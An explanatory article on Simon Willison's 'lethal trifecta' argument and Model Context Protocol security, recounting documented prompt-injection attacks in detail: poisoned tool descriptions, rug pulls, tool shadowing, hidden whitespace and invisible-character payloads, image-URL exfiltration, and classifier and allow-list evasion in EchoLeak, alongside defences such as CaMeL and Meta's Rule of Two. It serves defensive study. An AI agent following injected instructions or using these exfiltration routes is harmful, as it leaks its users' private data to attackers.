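# Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" argument about AI agents and the Model Context Protocol

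## Prompt injection and Willison's April 2025 warning about MCP

The lethal trifecta is a rule of thumb for the security of AI agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text, that can also call tools, such as functions for reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. According to the rule, an attacker can steal a user's data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, named the combination in June 2025. He had already made most of the argument two months earlier in a post about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to LLM applications. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced MCP in late 2024.

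Willison co-created Django, a popular web framework, and has written about attacks on LLM applications since 2022, when he coined "prompt injection" for a flaw that other people had found. Willison (2025) describes coining terms as a hobby and calls himself an opportunist with a blog in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. "Prompt injection" caught on, but many people guessed its meaning incorrectly, so he next chose "lethal trifecta", which nobody can understand without looking up what the three things are.

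### Trusted and untrusted text in one sequence

Willison usually explains the flaw with a translation app, as he did for lay listeners in an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk. The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate the following text into French, and the program appends whatever the user typed. If the user typed an order to drop the translation and recite a poem like a pirate, there is a good chance that the model will follow it, because the developer's instruction and the user's text arrive as one sequence with nothing firmly separating them. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 model in which this happened even when the developer's instruction warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) discussed Goodside's examples the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named the attack.

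Prompt injection is an attack in which an LLM follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if the user had given them. It becomes dangerous when the LLM can act on the user's behalf. For example, a stranger could send a message to someone whose assistant can read and send email, and the message could tell the assistant to find any password-reset emails, forward them to the stranger and delete the traces.

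The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, an older flaw with the same cause. Many programs query their databases in a language called SQL, and poorly written ones build the query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into, say, the username field. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL there can end the programmer's command and start another, such as one that deletes the table of users. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

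In 2022 Willison hoped that LLMs might also get separate slots for instructions and data. Niel Thiart pointed him to a GPT-3 model that already had them, but injection still worked through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of LLMs. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, written within days of coining the term, Willison (2022) had already said that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

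Current models do receive special markers that label each part of the sequence as coming from the user, a tool or another source. Developers intend the model to use a tool's text as information without following it as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these labels internally and found that models judge where a passage comes from by how it sounds. A line in a web page that reads like a user's request is represented inside the model as one, whatever its label. The labels are therefore a much weaker barrier than the database's separate channel.

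People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own rules. In a post on the difference, Willison (2024) classes an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection targets software built on top of the model. The user is usually the attacker in jailbreaking, but is the victim in the email example of prompt injection.

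The security firm Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, from the software-security foundation OWASP and the American research organisation MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping has some logic because both attacks work through crafted input, but they call for different defences.

Security engineers call a program in the email assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider tricks it into using someone else's authority for the outsider's ends. The assistant can search the mailbox and send mail because its owner allowed both. The stranger has neither permission and only needs a way to get text to the assistant.

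### How MCP connects tools to a model

MCP makes it easy to give such a deputy more authority. An MCP client is the application in which the user works, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and it contains the LLM. A server is a program that offers the client tools. Willison (2025) notes in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that people usually install and run MCP servers on their own computers rather than on remote machines.

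When the client starts, it asks each server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters (the values to fill in, such as a recipient and a message). The client adds all of this to the LLM's sequence of text. When the user later asks for something, the LLM picks a tool and fills in its parameters. The client passes the call to the server and adds the server's answer to the sequence.

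A server's text reaches the model through both tool descriptions and tool results, and the descriptions arrive before anyone has used a tool. The security researcher Johann Rehberger confirmed this by getting Claude Desktop to print the part of its prompt that contained the tools' titles, descriptions and parameter names. In *MCP*, a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, he concludes that connecting a malicious server is enough to give its author some control over the model.

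Model Context Protocol (2025), the edition in force in April 2025, includes the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The protocol's designers also wanted users to be able to combine many servers seamlessly. The server programs are isolated from each other, but text from every connected server ends up in the same sequence inside the model.

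### The post of 9 April 2025

Willison's post builds on Elena Cross's article *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, published a few days earlier, which collected the problems then known. Some were ordinary coding errors. For example, a server that displays notifications might paste the text of a message straight into an operating system command, so a command inside the message would run too. Cross cites the security firm Equixly, which found unsafe calls of this sort in over 43% of the MCP servers it tested. Willison still spends little time on these errors, since programmers know how to fix them. He found the other problems far more insidious.

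One problem is that a tool can change its definition after the user has approved it. Cross calls this a rug pull. The user approves a harmless tool on the first day, and by the seventh it is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. Willison thinks clients can prevent this one. They should show users each tool's description at the start and alert them if it changes.

Another attack is tool shadowing, where one server interferes with the tools of another. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security products for agents, had already tested it for its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Its researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server that adds numbers. The adding tool's description included a false notice that the email tool had to send all mail to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor's agent then sent every email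 to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool, and the log showed the wrong address only among the details of the email call.

Invariant Labs named the technique tool poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the LLM reads in full and the user normally doesn't see. In the simplest example, the tool adds two numbers but also has a third parameter for a side note. The description tells the model to read a settings file and the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and put their contents in the side note, which is sent to the attacker's server when the model calls the tool. The settings file often holds passwords for the user's other MCP servers, so the attacker can then steal from those servers too. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but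 the dialog didn't show the key.

Willison retells this attack in a simplified form, and more variants followed. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), posted later that April by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a version in which the poisoned description takes effect only when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation. Rehberger wrote the hidden instructions in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. This last trick weakens the defence of showing users the descriptions, because a careful user could read all of one and find nothing wrong.

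### Following the data out of WhatsApp

The central example in Willison's post combines a rug pull with shadowing. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer had published it two days earlier in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). In the example, the user has connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp server, whose tools search contacts, list messages and send messages, and to an attacker's server that offers a "fact of the day".

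At first the description of the fact tool is harmless, and the user approves it. The second time the server launches, it supplies a different description, and the client doesn't notify the user of the change. The new description contains instructions for the model to send every outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's phone number and to include a copy of the chats the agent has previously listed. When the user then asks the agent to send somebody a short greeting, the agent enters the attacker's number as the recipient and writes a message containing the greeting, a long run of blank space, and then the chat history.

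Cursor now asks the user to approve the call. The dialog shows a phone number, which someone who finds people by name probably won't recognize, and a message that seems to contain only the greeting. The stolen text is far to the right, and Cursor hides its horizontal scrollbar by default. The user clicks to run the tool, and WhatsApp delivers the history to the attacker.

The agent exfiltrates the private data (sends it out to the attacker) through the trusted server, using a tool the user approved for good reasons. The data never passes through the attacker's server. Invariant Labs observes that sandboxing the malicious server would not help, because the attack works through the server's description and its code is harmless. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't help either, since the agent reads and writes messages as the user would.

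Invariant's researchers showed that the attack works but gave no figure for how often it succeeds. It steals only chats that the agent has already loaded. The researchers also had a product to sell. Still, they published every step, and none requires unusual skill.

On 9 April the researchers added a second experiment, without a malicious server. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent reads it when it lists the chats. The first version of the hidden text failed, and the researchers suspected that models give a tool's results less weight than its description. When they made the message imitate the format of the data around it, the agent leaked the user's contacts. Willison asked the same day what would happen if somebody sent a message like that to a user of the WhatsApp server, and the experiment answered his question for at least one agent, Cursor.

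### No flaw peculiar to MCP, and no general remedy

This second experiment supports a claim in Willison's post that later debate often overlooks. Invariant's researchers had announced a critical vulnerability in MCP, but Willison writes that the vulnerabilities "are not inherent to the MCP protocol itself" and appear wherever an LLM with tools may meet untrusted input. Embrace The Red describes a similar case outside MCP, in which Rehberger steered ChatGPT through the description of a tool that used OpenAPI, an older way of describing web services. Even a perfect system for vetting servers and freezing their descriptions would have let the WhatsApp message through, because the only server involved was not malicious.

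Willison argues that MCP adds to the risk of prompt injection by encouraging people to mix tools from many sources. In an August 2025 talk, he called this his biggest problem with the protocol because it leaves users to work out which combinations are dangerous, and he did not think it reasonable to ask that of them.

Willison also admitted that he had no solution, and headed a section of the post "I don't know what to suggest". The industry had known about prompt injection for more than two and a half years and still had no convincing defence. He was not telling people to give up on tool use, which he was about to add to his own LLM software, but he had "no idea how to make it universally safe".

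Willison gives advice to three groups. Client developers should assume that attackers will try to trigger tool calls with malicious instructions, and should let users see what is happening, including by not hiding scrollbars. Server developers should consider how much damage a malicious instruction could do through their tools, and take particular care with anything that runs operating-system commands. Users should be careful about what they install and watch for dangerous combinations of tools.

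He also singles out the MCP specification's statement that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, a capitalized SHOULD allows an implementer with a good reason to do otherwise, while MUST marks an absolute requirement. Willison suggests reading every SHOULD in that passage as a MUST.

The specification's position was odder than his post conveys. Its front page used "must" rather than "should", stating that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That line was already in the first edition, Model Context Protocol (2024). But the "must" is in lower case, and under the document's own rule such words are binding only in capitals. In the Model Context Protocol text of March 2025, the designers also conceded that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The same page advises treating descriptions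 of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the designers knew of the danger. Human approval is still only a SHOULD in the July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

Even a MUST would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because Cursor asked for approval and the user gave it on a screen that hid the important part. Willison's remark about scrollbars is therefore more important than it seems, since approval protects only users who can see and understand what the agent is about to do. His post has no evidence on how well people do this in practice.

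Willison's April 2025 warning already contains the outline of his lethal trifecta argument. He warns that combining untrusted input with any tool that can act for the user lets an attacker make the tool do whatever the attacker wants. He then describes "the other toxic combination", made up of "private data, untrusted instructions and exfiltration vectors", and adds that MCP tools can easily create it. He covers this combination in one sentence and doesn't name it. The WhatsApp server fits the description even without a second server, because the chat history is private, anyone with the user's number can add text to it, and the tool for sending messages can send the history out.

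## The three conditions for data theft and the case against filters

In May 2025 Invariant Labs found that the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, had a combination like the WhatsApp server's. Its report *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has installed nothing malicious. The user owns a public repository and some private ones, and has connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the attacker files one that contains instructions for an agent. When the user later asks the agent to look at the open issues, it reads the attacker's text, fetches data from the private repositories and writes it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where the attacker and anyone else can read it.

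Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner carried out the attack on their own demonstration repositories. The public one was a Pacman game. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and published the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

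GitHub's server had worked as designed, so the researchers concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. They recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, using a rule that their own product enforces outside the model. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning traffic between its MCP server and public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This closes one route for stolen credentials but does not protect other private data, such as salaries.

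In April, Willison worried about people combining several MCP servers. On 26 May, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he pointed out that the GitHub MCP server alone supplied everything an attacker needed. He called this combination "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection", three weeks before he set out the argument in full.

### How wide the conditions are

That statement came on 16 June. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions:

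- **Access to private data.** He notes that people often connect tools precisely to give an agent this access.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** This covers any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the LLM. An email inbox meets this condition as well as the previous one.
- **The ability to communicate externally.** Any channel counts if it could carry stolen data to the attacker.

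External communication includes any web request, even if the agent has no tool for sending messages, because the requested address can contain data. For example, the model's answer might include an image stored on the attacker's server, with a password that the model has added to the end of the image's address. When the user's application requests the image to display it, the attacker's server records the address, including the password. A link works the same way once the user clicks it.

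Researchers had used the image route against GitLab's chatbot that May. In September, Abi Raghuram found a less obvious route in the note-taking service Notion. Hidden text in a PDF got Notion's agent to put a client list into a web address and submit it as a search query, which delivered the list to the attacker.

Willison's June post lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. He therefore thinks external communication is generally the easiest condition to remove.

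### EchoLeak

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how hard it can be to close every route. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. Aim Labs reported the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The attacker sends the employee an email containing hidden instructions. These take effect when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by covering many topics that employees might ask about, such as parental leave. The instructions direct Copilot to choose the most sensitive information it has and put it in the address of an image. The application then loads the image, which sends the data out without the employee clicking anything.

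Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but Aim Labs worded the email as if it were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Another filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The application also loaded images only from an allow-list of domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The attack sent the data to Teams, which relayed it to the attacker.

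The classifier was a guardrail, which, like a prompt or filter, detects or discourages attacks only some of the time. The allow-list was a deterministic limit, which ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. It failed because Microsoft had put too much on it. Engineers can find and correct that kind of mistake, but they cannot list every wording of a malicious instruction.

Removing external communication takes careful work because mistakes are easy to make. Salesforce's allow-list included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data there. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the EchoLeak flaw before the fix.

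### The argument and its arithmetic

Willison argues that LLMs cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source, so some wording will get past the model and whatever filter surrounds it. Attackers can keep trying new wordings, and in an agent that meets all three conditions, one success is enough to steal data. He concludes that a guardrail can make theft less likely, but only removing one of those conditions reliably prevents it.

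Guardrail vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web application security. He had said the same of 99% in April in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), observing that an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

The arithmetic supports Willison's case against filters if each attempt is independent. When a filter misses an attack with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A filter that stops 95% of attacks has about a 64% chance of missing at least one in 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). One that stops 99% has about a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The better filter makes the attacker send about five times as many emails for a similar chance of success, which costs very little.

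Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A filter that recognizes a trick will probably stop later copies of it too, so repeating the same attack gains less than the formula implies. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than the formula implies, and can reuse a successful wording against other users of the same product. The 95% is also an average over the attacks the vendor chose to test, and new attacks may succeed far more often.

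### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes a malicious text, scores the defended system's response and revises the most promising attempts. Several of the fourteen researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the defences' original evaluations, which had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, the reported success rates for attackers were near zero in most cases. The adaptive attacks got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

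The table gives some of their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting uses markers to direct the model's attention to trusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request to summarize what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
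|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. MELON had looked perfect against the fixed attack, but when the researchers gave the search program full knowledge of MELON's design, it quickly found texts that had no harmful effect whenever the agent was summarizing.

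The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them. Individual attempts were often unlikely to work, and in one challenge that combined MELON with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions did. This is good evidence for Willison's premise about persistence, since participants still beat a defence that stopped more than 99% of submissions.

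It also shows why attempts shouldn't be treated as independent. The search program, which repeated one method, could make 800 attempts per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A crowd of people with different ideas succeeded in every scenario.

The experiment was harsher than many real attacks because the search program could see the agent's responses and, for the classifiers, their confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email normally can't. Some of the 12 defences were also built against jailbreaking, which is a different problem. The results also depended on the underlying model. The search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, although the researchers expected a larger budget to raise that. Models released in 2026 resist injection much better. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks,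 and hope that better testing will lead to reliable defences. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, doubts this will happen any time soon.

### The Economist's case for redundancy

In September 2025 The Economist suggested that AI engineers should learn from Victorian engineers, who could not be sure of the quality of their iron and so built in extra strength. The article criticized AI engineers for treating security holes as errors they could fix permanently with more training data or better prompts. Willison mostly agreed that building on LLMs resembles physical engineering, since LLMs' behaviour varies, but he rejected the approach for security because an adversary will look for the 1% of attacks that get through.

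His reply is convincing about filters. Two filters that each stop 95% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were unrelated, but an attacker can design a single text to pass both. The load on a bridge, by contrast, isn't deliberately aimed at its weakest girder. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors, and EchoLeak got past three layers of defence.

Redundancy is more useful for limiting the loss. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that are separate from live systems and have strict spending limits, so that an attacker who steals them gains little.

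### Damage without theft

A more serious objection is that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who gets an agent to delete files or make a payment can do plenty of harm without seeing any private data. Willison concedes this and has welcomed a rule from Meta that covers both kinds of attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, draws on the lethal trifecta and on an older rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Since 2019 Chromium's programmers have had to choose at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

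- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a reservation. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. For an email assistant, Meta suggests reading only messages from trusted senders, working without sensitive data, or having a person check drafts before they go to untrusted recipients.

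Willison liked the addition of changing state, but then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state "safe". This combination can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data. One of the rule's authors agreed, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author explained that the rule sets a minimum standard, and that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to those systems could change things only somewhere like an isolated test environment. This largely answers Willison's objection, but the rule now depends on developers correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

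### Building agents that keep all three conditions

Removing a condition makes an agent less useful. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposes an alternative called CaMeL, which allows all three conditions but controls how data moves between them.

CaMeL builds on a two-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged LLM receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted content and has no tools. It stores its answers in named variables, which the privileged LLM can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

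The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined LLM has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined LLM may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged LLM will send the document there without seeing the substitution.

CaMeL prevents this in several steps:

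1. The privileged LLM turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before the agent reads anything untrusted.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, with who may read it. The address inherits the untrusted label of the notes.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow an email to a known address but require the user's approval for an unknown one.

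Ordinary code makes this check, so no wording in the notes can change its result. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it didn't rely on more AI to detect attacks. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their experiment because in most of the scenarios the agent fixed its plan before seeing the malicious text, so their attacks were bound to fail.

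CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In tests reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini completed 77% of tasks without a defence and 53% with CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63% to 28%. CaMeL also cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on the Gemini model from 50% to 0.3%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of a set of banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half its rate with them off.

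*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports a test in which CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks and completed 27.5% of tasks, while a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% and completed 90%. The filter can look like the better choice on these figures, but the attacks were prepared test cases, and an attacker who adapted to PromptArmor might do considerably better.

Newer designs sacrifice less usefulness for security. *The LLMbda Calculus* introduces a system called Randori that completed roughly twice as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs and, if the plan breaks a rule, has the privileged LLM repair it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts it to groups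 of agents.

Developers can also choose simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this to some degree:

- The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
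- The agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry could alter the message but not the recipient.
- Separate LLMs each read one document and return a tightly limited answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious file can then do little more than pass itself off as an invoice.
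- A privileged LLM directs a quarantined one, as in Willison's design.
- The agent writes a program, as in CaMeL.
- The system deletes the user's prompt from the model's text before the model replies, which protects against instructions in the prompt itself.

All six patterns restrict what the agent can do. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, called this trade-off unpopular but realistic.

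He nevertheless writes in the June post that neither paper helps end users who mix and match tools. Both are written for developers, who can decide which tools an application has and how their results reach the model. Someone who adds servers to an ordinary MCP client controls only the choice of tools, and the client puts whatever the tools return straight into the model's input. CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain security policies. Willison is nervous about asking this of users, because after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's cloud permission system.

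This limit comes more from the available clients than from the designs. Meta suggests that MCP tools could declare which of its three properties they have, which would let software block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. Willison hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. For now, he tells people who combine their own tools that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely.

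## The Supabase leak and whether careful users can combine tools safely

In mid-2025, soon after the GitHub attack, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers. On 6 July, Willison (2025) described it in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* as another case of the lethal trifecta.

### From a support ticket to the token table and back

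Suppose a business keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database. Another table in the same database holds secret tokens, which let the business's software log in to outside services. Row-level security, a set of rules on which rows each user may see, keeps customers out of that table. The tokens leave it in four steps:

1. The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an agent.
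2. A developer at the business asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor's agent queries the database through the Supabase server, using a powerful role that row-level security does not restrict.
3. The agent reads the ticket, treats the attacker's text as a request and reads the table of tokens.
4. The agent adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

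General Analysis built this scenario as a demonstration, and Supabase later wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

Willison observed that most MCP attacks of this kind require a user to combine several servers, but that Supabase's server, like GitHub's, provided all three conditions on its own. He credited Supabase for recommending a read-only mode in its documentation. Read-only mode removes the external communication condition, because the stolen data in this attack leaves through a write to the database.

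Read-only mode prevents the leak only while the agent has no other way to send data. If the developer also connects a server that sends email or posts to Slack, the agent can read the tokens through the read-only connection and send them out through the other server. The Supabase connection is then no longer safe, even though it hasn't changed. Willison thought the risk "enormous" even in read-only mode and urged Supabase to warn its users much more explicitly.

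Supabase's current documentation recommends read-only mode and links to a page on the security risks. Read-only mode is a deterministic limit, because the server runs each query as a database user without write permission and disables the other tools that can make changes, but it is optional. The documentation also recommends restricting the server to one project. That would not have stopped General Analysis's attack, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database.

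### Supabase's side

That July, an engineer working on the server replied on the forum Hacker News that Supabase had made several changes a few weeks earlier. It had begun to encourage read-only mode and had wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them. It had also written automated tests to check that the attack failed on weaker models. After these changes, the published attacks stopped working, even on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer called the changes mitigations and said that prompt injection was still generally unsolved. Supabase was also planning more precise permissions, more warnings and a model to detect injections.

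The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it, and had not answered the company's messages. Advance notice would have given Supabase time to warn its customers, but by the engineer's account, no patch could have removed the underlying problem.

Other commenters doubted that the wrapping would work. One, posting as tptacek, compared it to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust, an approach that had "never, ever worked". Tptacek wanted one LLM context to read the tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code enforcing rules between them. Cursor has only one context, so tptacek thought it "insane" to connect it to a production database, the live one that holds real customers' data.

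Supabase came to a similar view about production data. The section "Where We Got It Wrong" in its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) covers the warnings around query results and some experiments with classifiers, which "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The company now advises customers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymized copies instead. It also advises them to keep manual approval on, limit which tools the model can use and log its queries. For companies that run the whole system, including the LLM, Supabase suggests CaMeL.

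Supabase said it had never offered a hosted MCP server, only open-source code for others to run, although it has since launched a hosted one. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which "remain[s] fully enforced", but conceded that the server in the demonstration had operated with higher privileges. Supabase is right that the database enforced its rules, but this makes little difference to the victim because those rules exempt the role the server used.

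Supabase's September post credits Willison with the lethal trifecta and lists his three conditions, but then restates them "in technical terms" as an LLM that interprets natural language, autonomous tool calling, and access to private data. The restated list omits untrusted content and replaces external communication with tool calling of any kind. An agent that summarizes its owner's diary and can't send anything out would meet all three of Supabase's conditions but only one of Willison's. Read-only mode removes one of Willison's conditions but none of Supabase's. Access to private data is the only condition on Supabase's list that a customer can remove and still have an agent, which fits the company's advice to keep agents away from production.

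That advice is sound, but it may not reach the people who most need it. The post's author at first wanted to dispute the demonstration's setup, then accepted that many people who build software by prompting an AI have no development database. They work directly on the production one, often alone and without a security team.

### Willison's claim about end users

In an August 2025 talk, Willison called MCP's demands on users unreasonable and described its mix-and-match design as "outsourcing critical security decisions to our users".

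To make those decisions, a user has to know not only whether each server is well made, but also what every tool can read, who else can write to the places it reads from, and every way any tool could send data out. Adding a server can change whether the ones already installed are safe to use, as the read-only database example shows.

Willison collects similar cases on his blog under *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In June 2025 researchers at Cato Networks attacked the MCP server of Atlassian, a maker of work-tracking software. An outsider filed a support ticket, and an employee's agent processed it with the employee's permissions and returned internal data to the outsider in the ticket. As with GitHub and Supabase, one server supplied all three conditions.

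*When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack that started with an email. Many companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Researchers at Zenity Labs emailed in a ticket with hidden instructions for Cursor's agent to look for an access token in the developer's code, and the agent sent the token out in a web address. The instructions described what the token looked like, because models often refuse an open request to steal credentials. A developer could easily think of Jira as an internal system and not realize that strangers can write to it by email.

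In September, after the attack on Notion through a PDF, Willison noted that Notion also offered connections to GitHub, Gmail and Jira. Any of them could give an attacker another way to get data out, and Notion left the choice of connections to users who were "unlikely to understand the nature of the threat".

### What vendors and the specification ask of users

Vendors answer that users can protect themselves by choosing servers carefully and checking what the agent does. When Zenity Labs reported the Jira attack, Cursor called it a known issue and said it recommends reviewing every server before installation and using only those that access trusted content. Willison replied that keeping out untrusted content is difficult because attackers have many ways to introduce it. Reviewing the Jira server would also have revealed no problem, since the danger came from the company's email settings.

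Approving each call looks more promising, and Supabase says most clients ask for approval by default. In General Analysis's scenario, the developer asked for a list of tickets and the agent then queried a table of tokens. Someone who read that query before approving it would have had a good chance of stopping the attack. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but warns of user fatigue ("it will happen") and of text displayed off screen.

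MCP's designers rely on users in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol overview from July 2026 states that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". A client can get consent with a dialog box, but it has no comparable way to ensure that the user understands. The protocol's page on tools says that clients should show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid exfiltration. But the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so a client that never shows the inputs can still comply.

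The designers place a firmer requirement on servers, which MUST "sanitize tool outputs". Supabase tried to do this by wrapping query results, but nobody has a reliable way to do it for text that an LLM will read. The page's security advice also covers only single tools and single calls, so it doesn't help a user judge whether a set of servers is dangerous in combination.

### How quickly the three conditions accumulate

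Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the trifecta's three capabilities are among MCP tools. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, offering 12,230 tools, from two public directories and an open-source list. An LLM sorted the tools by capability, three reviewers checked its labels, and the researchers then ran the suspicious tools in a real client. They confirmed that 1,062 tools, on 370 servers, could take in outside content, read private data or send data out.

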